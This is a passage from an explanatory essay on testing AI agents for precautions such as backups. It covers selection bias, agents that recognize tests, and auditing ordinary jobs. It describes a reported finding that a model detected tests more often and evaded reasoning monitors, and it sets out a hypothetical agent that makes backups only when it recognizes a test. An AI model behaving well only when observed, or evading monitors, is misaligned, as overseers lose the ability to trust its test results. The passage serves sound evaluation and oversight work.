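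Even if nobody trains on the test, choosing the best scorer from many candidates weakens the result. If a developer tests 14 agents that each fail in 1% of episodes, the chance that at least one completes 300 episodes without a failure is about 50%. The rule of three applies to an agent chosen before the test, so the winner needs a new test.

### Agents that recognize a test

A language model may also detect that it is in a test and behave better than it would on a real job. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was in a test and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make good test results harder to trust, though they don't show that the model takes more precautions in tests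 than elsewhere.

Suppose an agent makes a backup whenever it recognizes a test and never otherwise. If it recognizes 90% of test episodes, it will skip the backup in about 30 of every 300, and the tester will notice. If it recognizes 99.9%, about three-quarters of 300-episode tests will show no skipped backups. The tester would then conclude that the agent skips less than 1% of backups, when it skips all of them on real jobs.

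Matched worlds could make it easier for an agent to recognize that it is being tested, because few real manuals print the probability of a disaster next to the loss and the price of preventing it. The tester can spread these numbers over several documents, as they would be in a company, but then an agent might fail because it didn't find them rather than because it weighed them badly. Running one version with the numbers together and one with them spread out would help the tester distinguish these two causes.

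Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case of a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only then. They suggest building a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some small probability to anything the model might meet after release, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. So far, their methods work on single tokens from very small models.

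Precautions are more practical to check, because they also leave evidence on real jobs. An auditor can search the records of ordinary work for a backup and restore a copy of it on a separate machine to see whether it works. The agent has no test to recognize, and choosing jobs at random keeps it from learning which ones the auditor tends to pick.

Such an audit can begin only once the agent is in use, but it doesn't require a disaster. Auditing one job is enough to expose an agent that never makes backups, even though the chance of a disaster during that job is one in 1,000.
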